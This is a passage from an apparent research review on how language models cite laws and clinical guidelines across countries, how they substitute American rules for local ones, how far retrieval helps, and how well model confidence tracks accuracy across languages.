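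A model that invents nothing can still cite the wrong provisions. The researchers compared each model's citations with the sections that the court had relied on. No model's F1 score from memory exceeded 0.60, and only five of the 20 open models scored above 0.16. Models lose points for citing sections that the court did not rely on, even though some may be relevant, so a low score does not mean that all of those citations are wrong. Three language models also graded the answers using the Thai bar's marking scheme. Claude Fable 5.1's answers from memory earned 7.4 out of 10, while no open model reached 4.

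*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) counted citations that misused real sources as well as citations to invented ones. The study tested 15 models without internet access on questions written by law students and the project's legal team. On a sample of 350 questions, the models cited a numbered law, article or ruling 5,140 times. Of these citations, 53.2 per cent were correct, 45.2 per cent pointed to a real source that did not support the claim, and 1.6 per cent pointed to a source that does not exist. GPT-5.4 was correct in 90 per cent of its citations and Nemotron 49B in 23 per cent.

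GPT-5.4 also graded the citations, including its own. A legal expert and two students graded a sample of the same answers without seeing its grades, and agreed with it in 91 per cent of cases about whether an answer contained a bad citation. In every disagreement, GPT-5.4 had missed a bad citation that the team found, so the true error rate may be higher. The check counted wrong and invented citations together, and a model without a register of rulings may misjudge whether an unfamiliar one exists, so the split between 45.2 and 1.6 per cent is less certain than the total.

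The hardest Colombian questions required exact details. Four of the ten lowest-scoring questions asked which article of a 2022 law on conciliation governed a particular matter, and three asked which judge wrote a ruling. Models did better when asked to explain the difference between two legal concepts, which they can do from general knowledge of the law.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) offers evidence of how a real source ends up attached to the wrong claim. Demir took multiple-choice questions about what American cases had decided and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct answer with a similar holding from another case. Models could choose "none of the listed holdings", but six models that generate text still chose a holding 38 to 86 per cent of the time. Most of the six were small or inexpensive, and they had a list to choose from. If models behave similarly when they answer without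 a list, they will make this error most often where they have learned the fewest local authorities.

Models may cite case law less reliably than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the references in answers by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and found that 66.9 per cent of the cited precedents were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8 per cent of the cited laws. Models can also handle statutes badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions on the written part of a Polish exam in procurement law. Some of the statutes they cited did not exist, and they applied others to irrelevant points.

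The three studies with counts measure different things:

| Legal system | What counted as an error | Who or what checked | Errors, share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | A section that does not exist | Software with a statute register | 0 to 53%, depending on the model |
| Colombia | A source that does not exist or does not support the claim | GPT-5.4, with a sample checked by people | 10 to 77%, depending on the model |
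| Japan | A reference that is false or misquoted | One law graduate | 15% for laws, 67% for precedents |

These figures cannot be used to rank the three countries, because the models, questions and definitions all differ. They do suggest that counting only invented sources misses most errors, at least in Colombia.

Thailand and Colombia are also large countries with active law faculties and substantial online records. None of the 53 benchmarks that Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed covers an African country or a Pacific island state. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier review of 41 benchmarks that found only six from Latin America, all Brazilian. Researchers have therefore done the least counting of invented authority in the places where it may be most common.

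### Naming the guideline behind medical advice

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the medical equivalent in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They collected 3,418 clinical guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and extracted 32,155 recommendations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applied it. They then tested whether eight other models could identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from.

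The models identified between 71 and 90 per cent of the recommendations but named only 3.6 to 29.7 per cent of the guidelines correctly. GPT-5 did best on titles, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 13.2 per cent, and none of the others passed 8 per cent. Naming the guideline was the harder task, because the recommendation appeared in the conversation but the title did not. Still, a model can evidently recognise sound advice without being able to name its source.

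None of the eight models named more than 60 per cent of the guideline titles for any country, region or organisation. Most did best on guidelines from Britain, the United States and WHO. Four did not name any guidelines from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a small specialist body.

GPT-5 led in most places, but DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, all from Chinese companies, beat it on guidelines from mainland China. Tan and colleagues suggest that the Chinese developers optimised their models more for local guidelines. If so, a low score for a country may partly reflect a developer's choice of training data, which the developer could change.

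A model that fails to give the right guideline title may have invented one, named another real guideline or given no title. It may also have named a different edition that contains the same recommendation. The American advice on annual flu vaccination, for example, appears in both the 2022–23 and 2024–25 guidelines, so a model could name a real source for it and still not match the title in the answer key. Reporting invented, outdated and missing titles separately would show how much of the failure is fabrication.

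The benchmark also provides little evidence about underrepresented jurisdictions. Canada, Britain and Germany supply 63 per cent of the recommendations, and the benchmark includes no country in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The newest model tested dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

### Why court records cannot give error rates

Fabricated citations regularly reach the courts. Demir reports that Damien Charlotin's worldwide database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations on 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support.

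The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three such cases in Britain in February 2025. By late October 2026, his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had 100 entries (Lee, 2026). On his provisional count, 64 per cent concern people or companies without a lawyer and 18 per cent concern lawyers or their firms. The tracker includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones, and the number of entries may differ from the number of judgments. Lee warns that the figures do not establish error rates for different groups.

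They cannot establish rates for different countries either. The number of recorded matters depends on at least five quantities:

recorded matters = filings × share written with AI × share of those with a fabricated citation × share detected × share published and recorded

In this invented example, fabricated citations are ten times as common in AI-written filings in country B as in country A, but country A has 20 times as many recorded matters:

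| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Written with AI | 20% | 10% |
| Of those, containing a fabricated citation | 0.5% | 5% |
| Of those, detected | 40% | 10% |
| Of those, published and recorded | 50% | 20% |
| Recorded matters | 200 | 10 |

A fabrication is also counted only if someone notices it. Liu and colleagues observe that when the person who files a document does not check its citations, the task falls to opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges. Exposing an invented judgment is harder in countries without a complete register of real ones. The incident must then appear in a published decision, in a language and place that the database's compiler can search. Poorly represented jurisdictions are likely to do badly at each of these steps, so a low count is not evidence that models are reliable there.

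Court records also omit people who ask a chatbot for advice and never go to court, including those who give up a valid claim because of a wrong answer. Medicine has even fewer records to count, because no judge or opposing party routinely checks the guidelines that a chatbot cites to a patient.

In a controlled test, the total number of citations is known, so evaluators can calculate the rate of invented ones. Liu and colleagues did this for each version of ChatGPT they tested by checking every citation it produced. An evaluator could set similar drafting tasks under the law of several countries, but would need a complete register of each country's judgments to tell an invented case from an unpublished one.

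## Giving one place's rule as another's, and how far supplying the local text helps

Checking citations against a complete register of laws and judgments would expose an invented case but not a substitution error, in which a chatbot gives a real rule from the wrong place. If a chatbot gave the Kenyan worker Australia's 21-day limit and cited section 394 of the Fair Work Act 2009, the citation would be genuine. To find the error, a checker has to compare the source's jurisdiction with the worker's.

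Often the answer contains no foreign citation that would reveal the error. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, describe Gemini models that used British terms, such as NHS pathways and calling 999, while applying criteria more typical of American practice. A British reader would mistake such an answer for local advice.

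Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season about Canadian accountants who had to correct AI guidance that applied American tax rules to their clients. They also cite a warning in a guide to British employment disputes that chatbots apply the wrong country's law and miss tribunal deadlines. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how common the error is.

If a user doesn't name a place, the model has to ask, stay general or assume one. Assuming one is different from substituting another place's rule for the one requested, but it can do the same harm. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, has a grading rule for American defaults. The grader first looks for an explicit sign that the user means the United States, such as the name of a state or a mention of Medicare. If there is no sign of any country, an answer fails when it presents American agencies, insurance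 schemes or employment concepts as if they applied everywhere. It passes if it says prominently that the information is American or tells the user to check local rules.

### Questions on which two places conflict

Most test questions can't show whether a model has given one place's rule as another's. If two countries both set a 21-day time limit, "21 days" is right in both, and an evaluator can't tell which country's law the model used. To isolate the error, the evaluator needs questions on which the two places' rules conflict, and an answer key that records both. The evaluator can then mark each reply as giving the local rule, the other place's rule or neither.

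A wrong answer can match the foreign rule by coincidence. Suppose a time limit is nearly always one of ten common periods. A model that picked at random from the nine wrong ones would give the Australian period in 11 per cent of its errors. If it gave the Australian period in 60 per cent of its errors, guessing could not explain it. But if the question is which of two scans a doctor should order, and the two countries recommend different ones, every wrong answer matches the other country's recommendation, even when the model is guessing.

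In that case the evaluator can ask about both places and compare the errors. A model that has learned neither rule should make errors about equally often on both. A model that usually gives the American rule will do well on the American questions and badly on the others.

### American guidelines for patients elsewhere

*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for brain and spine imaging. Two neuroradiologists in Lille looked for situations in which an American medical society and a French, British, Canadian or European one gave conflicting advice about whether, when or how to scan a patient, or which scan to use. In acute stroke, for example, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour an early MRI.

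They wrote 30 descriptions of fictitious patients and gave them to OpenAI's o3 from the United States, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China in March and April 2025. When the prompt contained only the description, which did not say where the patient was, each model followed the American guideline by default in 27 of the 30 cases. With the descriptions translated into French, the models still followed it in 24 to 26 cases.

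The language of the question mattered more in Wang and Suresh's comparison of English and Chinese prompts. French may be a weaker clue to the country than Chinese, especially when the competing guideline is British or Canadian. Bazerbachi and colleagues think models prefer American practice mainly because American sources dominate the medical literature. The agreement between models from three continents fits that explanation. But the test included no Chinese guidelines, so it can't show whether DeepSeek prefers American practice to Chinese. When Tan and colleagues asked models to name guidelines, DeepSeek did better than GPT-5 on those from mainland China.

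The researchers then named the guideline they wanted the models to follow. They repeated the test with web search on, and again with the full guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows how often each model followed the named guideline.

| Guideline and model | Named only | With web search | With the guideline attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| American: o3 | 77% | 90% | 100% |
| American: Mistral Large | 80% | 83% | 93% |
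| American: DeepSeek R1 | 87% | 80% | 93% |
| Other: o3 | 37% | 80% | 90% |
| Other: Mistral Large | 30% | 63% | 80% |
| Other: DeepSeek R1 | 30% | 50% | 87% |

Naming a non-American guideline helped somewhat. The models followed it in at most three of 30 cases when it wasn't named, and in nine to 11 when it was. The paper does not report what they recommended in the remaining cases, but they rarely suggested a wrong or invented scan, so most of those answers were probably the American recommendation.

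Averaged over the three models, the gap between American and other guidelines was 49 points when the models had only the guideline's name, 20 with web search and 10 with the guideline attached. The last gap was not statistically significant for any single model, but 30 cases are too few to detect a ten-point difference reliably, and the gap was in the same direction for all three. Some of the improvement may also have come from a change of set-up, because the researchers ran the search and attachment tests on the companies' chat websites and the others through the programming interfaces.

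Medical training did not remove the preference for American guidelines. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model from Google, followed the named American guideline in 15 of 30 cases in English and the named non-American guideline in one.

### American and international editions of the same reference

Bergamaschi and colleagues ran a much larger test with newer models, using *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference work with American and international editions. A Gemini model compared the two editions on 82 topics and listed differences in matters such as preferred drugs, dose limits and diagnostic thresholds. For each difference, it wrote a patient description and two sets of grading criteria, one for each edition, which produced 731 pairs.

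Seven Gemini models wrote management plans for these patients from prompts that named the region. Another Gemini model graded the plans on a four-point scale, and only the top grade counted as following the guidance. The paper reports average scores with the matching edition and the size of the changes. The other scores in this table are calculated from these figures.

| What the models had | American scenarios | International scenarios | Gap |
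|---|---|---|---|
| The patient and the region | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| Web search as well | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| The matching edition instead | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

Web search raised the international score by 4.2 points, and the matching edition of the guideline raised it by 18.9. The two narrowed the gap between the American and international scores by similar amounts, because the matching edition also raised the American score by about 13 points. Reporting only the gap would make search look nearly as good as the matching edition, even though the international score was about 15 points lower with search.

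The researchers also gave the models the wrong edition, such as the American one for an international patient. All seven scored below their own baselines on both American and international scenarios. The models evidently follow the text they are given, even when it comes from the wrong place. Retrieval can therefore cause substitution errors as well as prevent them.

Gemini models found the differences, wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. The grading model agreed exactly with physicians on 89 per cent of 200 plans, all of which concerned American guidance. The researchers acknowledge that the regional scenarios still need independent validation. If the grader shares the other models' bias toward American guidance, it might accept an American answer to an international question, which would make the gap look too small.

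The remaining gap of 5.4 points is also hard to interpret. The international edition draws on guidelines from several countries, including the United States, so its advice may be harder to apply to one patient. The 49-point gap in neuroradiology is not directly comparable with the 11-point gap here, because Bazerbachi and colleagues chose direct conflicts in a single specialty and tested older models, while the *BMJ* pairs include subtler differences across many fields.

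### Does the American preference extend to thinly represented jurisdictions?

Both studies compare the United States mainly with wealthy countries whose guidelines are easy to find. Bergamaschi and colleagues say that neither edition captures the adaptations that low- and middle-income countries need. The conclusion that models must do even worse on Kenya or Honduras depends on three assumptions.

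Models probably know Kenyan rules less well than British or French ones, given the evidence on document counts and geographic gaps. A second claim is that a model without the local rule borrows one from elsewhere rather than guessing, abstaining or giving general advice. Evidence for borrowing is mixed outside medicine, since the models in Alrajeh's study never gave a European article number for a right missing from the Saudi law.

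The third assumption is that the borrowed rule differs from the local one. Where a health ministry has adopted WHO's guidance unchanged, a model that repeats WHO's guidance will give the right local answer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* offers some evidence that this overlap matters. It reviews a tool that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used between July and September 2024. Physicians examined 1,469 records and found the tool's advice on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of them.

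This result is encouraging for routine care, but the consultations were ordinary ones, not chosen because Kenyan and American guidance conflicted. If the two conflicted in only 1 per cent of consultations, a model that always gave the American answer could still agree with the Kenyan guideline in the other 99 per cent. The reviewers also found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent of records, so agreement with guidelines did not make the advice safe.

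How often users receive a substituted rule depends on two quantities:

substitution errors per 100 questions = questions on which the rules conflict × share of those answered with the other place's rule

A test made only of questions on which two places' rules conflict measures how often a model gives the wrong place's rule in such cases. To estimate how many users are affected, an evaluator also needs a sample of real questions from the place concerned, to see how many involve a conflict.

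A model may also substitute a rule from a country other than the United States. It might answer a question about Liechtenstein with the Austrian or Swiss rule, or one about Senegal with the French rule. If the answer key listed only the American rule as a possible substitute, graders would count these replies as unexplained errors. The key should include the rules of any larger jurisdiction that shares the place's language or legal tradition.

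### What retrieval needs in order to work

If models lack the local rule, the obvious remedy is to give it to them. For retrieval to solve the problem, five things have to go right:

- The local text is available in a form that software can read.
- The stored copy is up to date.
- The search finds the relevant passage.
- The passage was in force on the date that matters.
- The model applies it correctly.

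A failure at any step can make the answer wrong. If each of the five steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the earlier ones have, all five succeed for 77 per cent of questions. At 80 per cent per step, that falls to 33 per cent.

A model may still answer correctly from memory when retrieval fails, but this is least likely where it has learned little about the place. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026), which describes a legal assistant small enough for a smartphone, says that Bangladesh's statutes are largely absent from standard training data, which leaves models with no reliable knowledge to fall back on.

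*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of retrieval under favourable conditions. It examined three American legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have vast, professionally maintained legal databases and had claimed that retrieval would eliminate or nearly eliminate false citations. In spring 2024 the researchers put 202 legal questions to each product and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

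| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The researchers also looked for the causes of each hallucination, which could have more than one. Authority that did not apply contributed to 23 to 38 per cent of each product's hallucinations. Either it came from the wrong jurisdiction or court, or a later case had overruled it. Poor searching contributed to 20 to 47 per cent.

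These products are more than two years out of date, so their error rates don't describe current tools. However, *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which tested several retrieval systems on everyday questions about Canadian case law, also reports high hallucination rates. It warns that automatic scoring of relevance and accuracy has limits, and its evaluation largely ignored whether a case was still current and how much authority the court had.

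### Getting hold of the local text

Thomson Reuters's Practical Law product had only a small library to search, made up of articles by the company's own lawyers, with no statutes or judgments, and it failed to give a complete answer to 62 per cent of the questions. A retrieval system for a country with few digitised texts would have the same difficulty, unless it supplemented them with foreign material.

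Sometimes the local text only needs to be scanned and indexed before it can be supplied to a model. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, did this for Kenya's national guidelines. Their software retrieved excerpts, a Gemini model used them to draft questions in English and Swahili, and Kenyan physicians refined the questions. The project shows that local guidelines can be made searchable, but it provides no evidence that retrieval helps models answer the questions, because it used retrieval to write them.

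Retrieval is meant to keep a model from giving one place's rule as another's, but it can introduce that error if the library is filled with foreign guidelines. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. The clinical guidance in its library of 87 documents comes from WHO, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, professional colleges and medical charities, among others. The national documents from Zanzibar and Tanzania cover scope of practice, competency standards, training and service standards, so much of the treatment advice probably comes from outside the country. This may be the best material available, but a midwife who sees a citation to a real guideline could mistake it for national policy.

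The library also has to be current. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote another 630 scenarios about guidance that the American edition of *BMJ Best Practice* had recently revised. Without any supplied text, the models followed the new guidance 70.9 per cent of the time on average. Supplying the revised text raised this by 15 percentage points, but supplying the old text pushed every model well below its baseline, so a stale library can be worse than none. For an offline smartphone tool, somebody has to update the library and get it onto every device.

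### Finding the right passage

Giving a model access to the local text is not enough if the search misses the relevant sections. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave models a search tool covering nearly every dated version of Thailand's statutes. Even when they restricted the search to law in force on the date of the case, the tool found the sections the court relied on only 48 per cent of the time. People describing a dispute seldom use the words of the statute, and Thai court decisions often rely on several sections.

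Small changes in wording can also change what a search finds. Ren gives the example of two almost identical questions about a pregnant patient. One said that she had "severe nausea", and the search found a passage naming suitable drugs. The other used the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum, and the search missed that passage, though it was still in the library, and found a definition and a student exercise instead. The assistant's second answer recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

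Searching is hardest for people who don't know what their problem is called. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five titles from a list of 354 American guidelines. Its choices included the right one for 97 per cent of treatment questions, where the illness was usually known, but for 56 per cent of questions that gave only symptoms and asked what the illness might be. A tenant who doesn't know the legal name for a deposit dispute may have a similar problem.

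Searching the open web can also bring up sources from other countries. In the same study, searches sometimes returned American or older sources alongside the one that applied. A thinly represented jurisdiction may have only one relevant page, while a large neighbour has hundreds with almost the same wording. Restricting the search to official local sites would help if those sites hold the text.

### Finding the version that applied

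The newest version of a law is not always the one that applies. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a Thai woman who died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not then list siblings as heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. A model that uses today's text will wrongly conclude that the sister should be paid, even though it will cite the correct section.

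The researchers tested 13 open models with a tool that searched current law, then with one that searched the law in force at the time. Searching the older text raised the average score by 0.11 out of 10 on questions about amended law and by 0.47 on questions about repealed law. The gains were about twice as large when the researchers supplied the right sections directly, because the search often missed them.

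In this test, software selected the right version using the date of the court's decision. A chatbot user may not give a date, or may give the wrong one. The older text also has to be available. Britain, Australia and Canada publish dated versions of their statutes. If a country publishes only the latest text, or only the original act and later amendments, someone has to reconstruct the older versions.

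### Applying the text correctly

A model can have the right passage and still get the answer wrong. One of the American tools that Magesh and colleagues tested stated a constitutional standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The three articles it cited in support all discussed the change, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

The Thai study tested the same models from memory, with the search tool, and with exactly the sections the court had used, which separates this failure from poor searching. The table shows marks out of 10 for five of the 13 open models.

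| Model | From memory | With search | With the right sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Pathumma 8B | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

All 13 models scored highest when given the right sections of the law, but none scored above 5.8. The researchers conclude that applying the law to the facts is the main remaining difficulty. The search tool did not help Pathumma and OpenThaiGPT, two small models that Thai developers adapted for Thai. Weaker models seldom used it. In a separate ranking of 33 models, including the leading commercial ones, search raised the scores of 27 and lowered those of six. The best model scored 7.8 with search.

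Supplying the law seems to reduce false citations. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, all three models gave fewer false or misquoted authorities when the prompt included the text of the relevant laws. Even then, error rates ranged from 5 per cent for Claude 3 Opus to 23 per cent for o3.

Ren found no such benefit. On 312 primary care cases written by Kenyan nurses, the assistant's answers contained 33 per cent of the key facts without retrieval and 28 per cent with it. A better search model did not eliminate this drop. Larger models also did worse with retrieval on a second set of medical questions, and the largest of Ren's Gemma models declined more than the smallest. The library usually contained something relevant, but the three passages the search selected often covered the right topic without the details the nurse needed.

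*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from its tests of leading models. It finds that retrieval quality matters most to the quality of legal answers, and that failed searches cause most hallucinations. Both results may be right for their own tasks. A legal question often depends on one provision, so a model that doesn't receive it is unlikely to answer correctly. A nurse's question about a sick child draws on general medicine, which the model's training partly covers, and an irrelevant passage may make its answer worse. Ren's test also used Kenyan cases with a library assembled for Zanzibar, and some of them, such as a burn, fell outside the library's focus on maternal and newborn care.

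In Bergamaschi and colleagues' main test, which used American guidance, every model did better with a short, structured extract than with the whole guideline. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance 96 per cent of the time when it had the right extract. The regional test supplied only whole guidelines, so shorter texts might eliminate some of the remaining errors on international patients.

Detecting failed searches would help, because the system could then answer without the retrieved text or warn the user. Ren tried using the search software's similarity score to detect them. The score ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A threshold high enough to exclude most irrelevant passages also excluded three-quarters of the best passages. On one earlier version of the assistant, the score did no better than chance at predicting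 whether retrieval would improve the answer.

There is even less evidence about other national guidelines. *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* tested retrieval over Colombia's maternal care guidelines with ten questions. A physician rated the best model, GPT-3.5, as 90 per cent accurate. If that means nine of the ten answers were correct, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent.

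Unlike the neuroradiology test, none of these studies of Thailand, Japan, Zanzibar or Colombia measures whether a model follows the local rule when it conflicts with a better-known foreign one. An evaluator could test this by posing each conflict question four times: from memory, with ordinary search, with the right local passage and with the foreign passage. If the model answers correctly only with the local passage, the problem is the search. If it still gives the foreign rule with that passage, improving the collection of documents it searches will not help.

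## Whether confidence falls when accuracy does

An evaluator needs to find out whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions about British employment law and 70 per cent about Kenyan. The lower accuracy does less harm if the model signals which Kenyan answers are doubtful, because a worker can take those to a lawyer and act on the rest. If every answer sounds equally sure, she has to check them all or accept that three in ten are wrong.

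### Where a confidence figure comes from

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence can be measured by the probability it gives to the option it picks. Researchers call this token probability, and chatbot users rarely see it. Stated confidence is a figure, such as "90 per cent", that the model writes when asked. The model generates this figure like any other text, so it may not match the token probability.

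Curran and colleagues measured confidence by whether a model's repeated answers agreed. This method works with any chatbot, but a model that has learned an outdated rule may repeat it every time. Most users can judge a model's confidence only from its wording, such as "I think" or "it is definitely".

### Measuring whether confidence is useful

In an invented example, Model A and Model B each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 90 per cent confidence for five answers, four of which are right, and 60 per cent for the other five, two of which are right. Model B gives 60 per cent for all ten.

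Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the distance between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For Model A, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. ECE doesn't show whether the model was too confident or not confident enough.

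The Brier score compares each answer's confidence with its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

For Model A this is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) ÷ 10 = 0.225. Lower is better. The score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC measures only that separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

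AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Model A's six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 17 ÷ 24 = 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

In selective answering, the system accepts only answers above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a person. Two figures describe the result:

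coverage = accepted answers ÷ all answers

selective accuracy = right accepted answers ÷ accepted answers

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Coverage at an 80% threshold | 50% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy at that threshold | 80% | none accepted |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check. Halving all of Model A's confidences would leave its AUROC at 0.71 and raise its ECE to 0.225. For this reason, *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) warns against using AUROC in place of a calibration measure.

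Real models can resemble Model B. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of fairly small models on multiple-choice questions in many languages. LLaMA3 answered only 27 per cent of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. It looked better calibrated in Yoruba than in Spanish, with an ECE of 0.08 compared with 0.18, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.58 compared with 0.72.

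The usual way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Researchers choose the number using questions whose answers they know. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error of two overconfident models. But selective answering, where the model answers only when its confidence is high enough, helped substantially only where the model was already accurate.

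Stated confidence tends to be worse calibrated than token probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probability across four models. The comparison gives token probability an advantage, because the researchers had recalibrated it beforehand.

### Confidence falls about half as far as accuracy

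*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and confidence in 14 languages. It tested 25 decision models, which are language models adapted to return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Software often acts on these probabilities without a person looking at them. The comparison used the same questions in English and in each other language, so differences in content could not affect it.

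The models were close to calibrated in English, where confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. In the 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, and confidence was 1.8 points lower. Accuracy was lower for every model in every one of these languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points |
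| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 |

How closely confidence followed accuracy also depended on the kind of task. On reasoning questions, both fell by 1.4 points. On questions of subject knowledge, the kind most like asking about a legal deadline or a drug, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3.

A few points of overconfidence can matter a great deal when software uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to accept. For each model, Du and colleagues found the lowest threshold at which 95 per cent of accepted English answers were right, then used the same threshold for the other languages. In Tamil, only 90 per cent of accepted answers were right. The table converts their averages into numbers per 1,000 questions.

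| | English | Tamil, English threshold | Tamil, its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 862 | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong answers among them | 43 | 80 | 30 |
| Answers sent to a person | 138 | 200 | 400 |

The English threshold sent more Tamil answers to a person, but the number of wrong answers that got through still nearly doubled. A threshold set for Tamil fixes this but requires 400 referrals per 1,000 questions, because the models' confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.90 in English.

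Setting a local threshold requires local questions with known answers. When the threshold was set on 50 such questions in Tamil, the accepted answers were 93.4 per cent accurate on the remaining items, compared with 94.8 per cent when it was set on 500. Du and colleagues also used 500 questions per language for temperature scaling, which lowered the average ECE outside English from 0.041 to 0.029 without changing any answers. For two of the models, no single temperature helped. A temperature chosen on English questions overcorrected and left the models about two points underconfident.

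These were open models of moderate size choosing from lists, so the figures don't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude. Within the test, results depended heavily on the underlying model. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7.

#### Translated questions that are too easy

Du and colleagues used a language model to translate about a fifth of the non-English items. On those, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points from English, compared with 4.1 points on items that people had translated or written. The tasks and languages in the two groups differed, so as a check, the researchers had the models answer the same questions in both kinds of translation.

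The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. On a reading test in Tamil, they scored 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the language model's. Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations are easier for models than text a person wrote because they stay close to the English original.

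In machine-translated tests such as GlobMed, fluent translations that follow the English closely can make a language gap look too small, and garbled translations are also a risk. A question written by a Swahili speaker would differ from both kinds of translation.

### When errors cancel out

Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, came to a seemingly conflicting conclusion about European languages. He tested three decision models on 11 sources in 27 languages and concluded that miscalibration varied more with the task than with the language. For the largest model, the gap between confidence and accuracy on parallel reading and topic questions varied by about 1.5 points across 26 languages, roughly what chance would produce. Across sources, the same model ranged from 7 points underconfident to 9 points overconfident. It was overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar.

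The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Du and colleagues found that overconfidence grew by less than a point in German, French and Spanish, too little for Imam's test to detect. They also found almost no loss of accuracy or confidence on topic questions, one of the two kinds that Imam used to compare languages. Both studies found overconfidence on knowledge questions.

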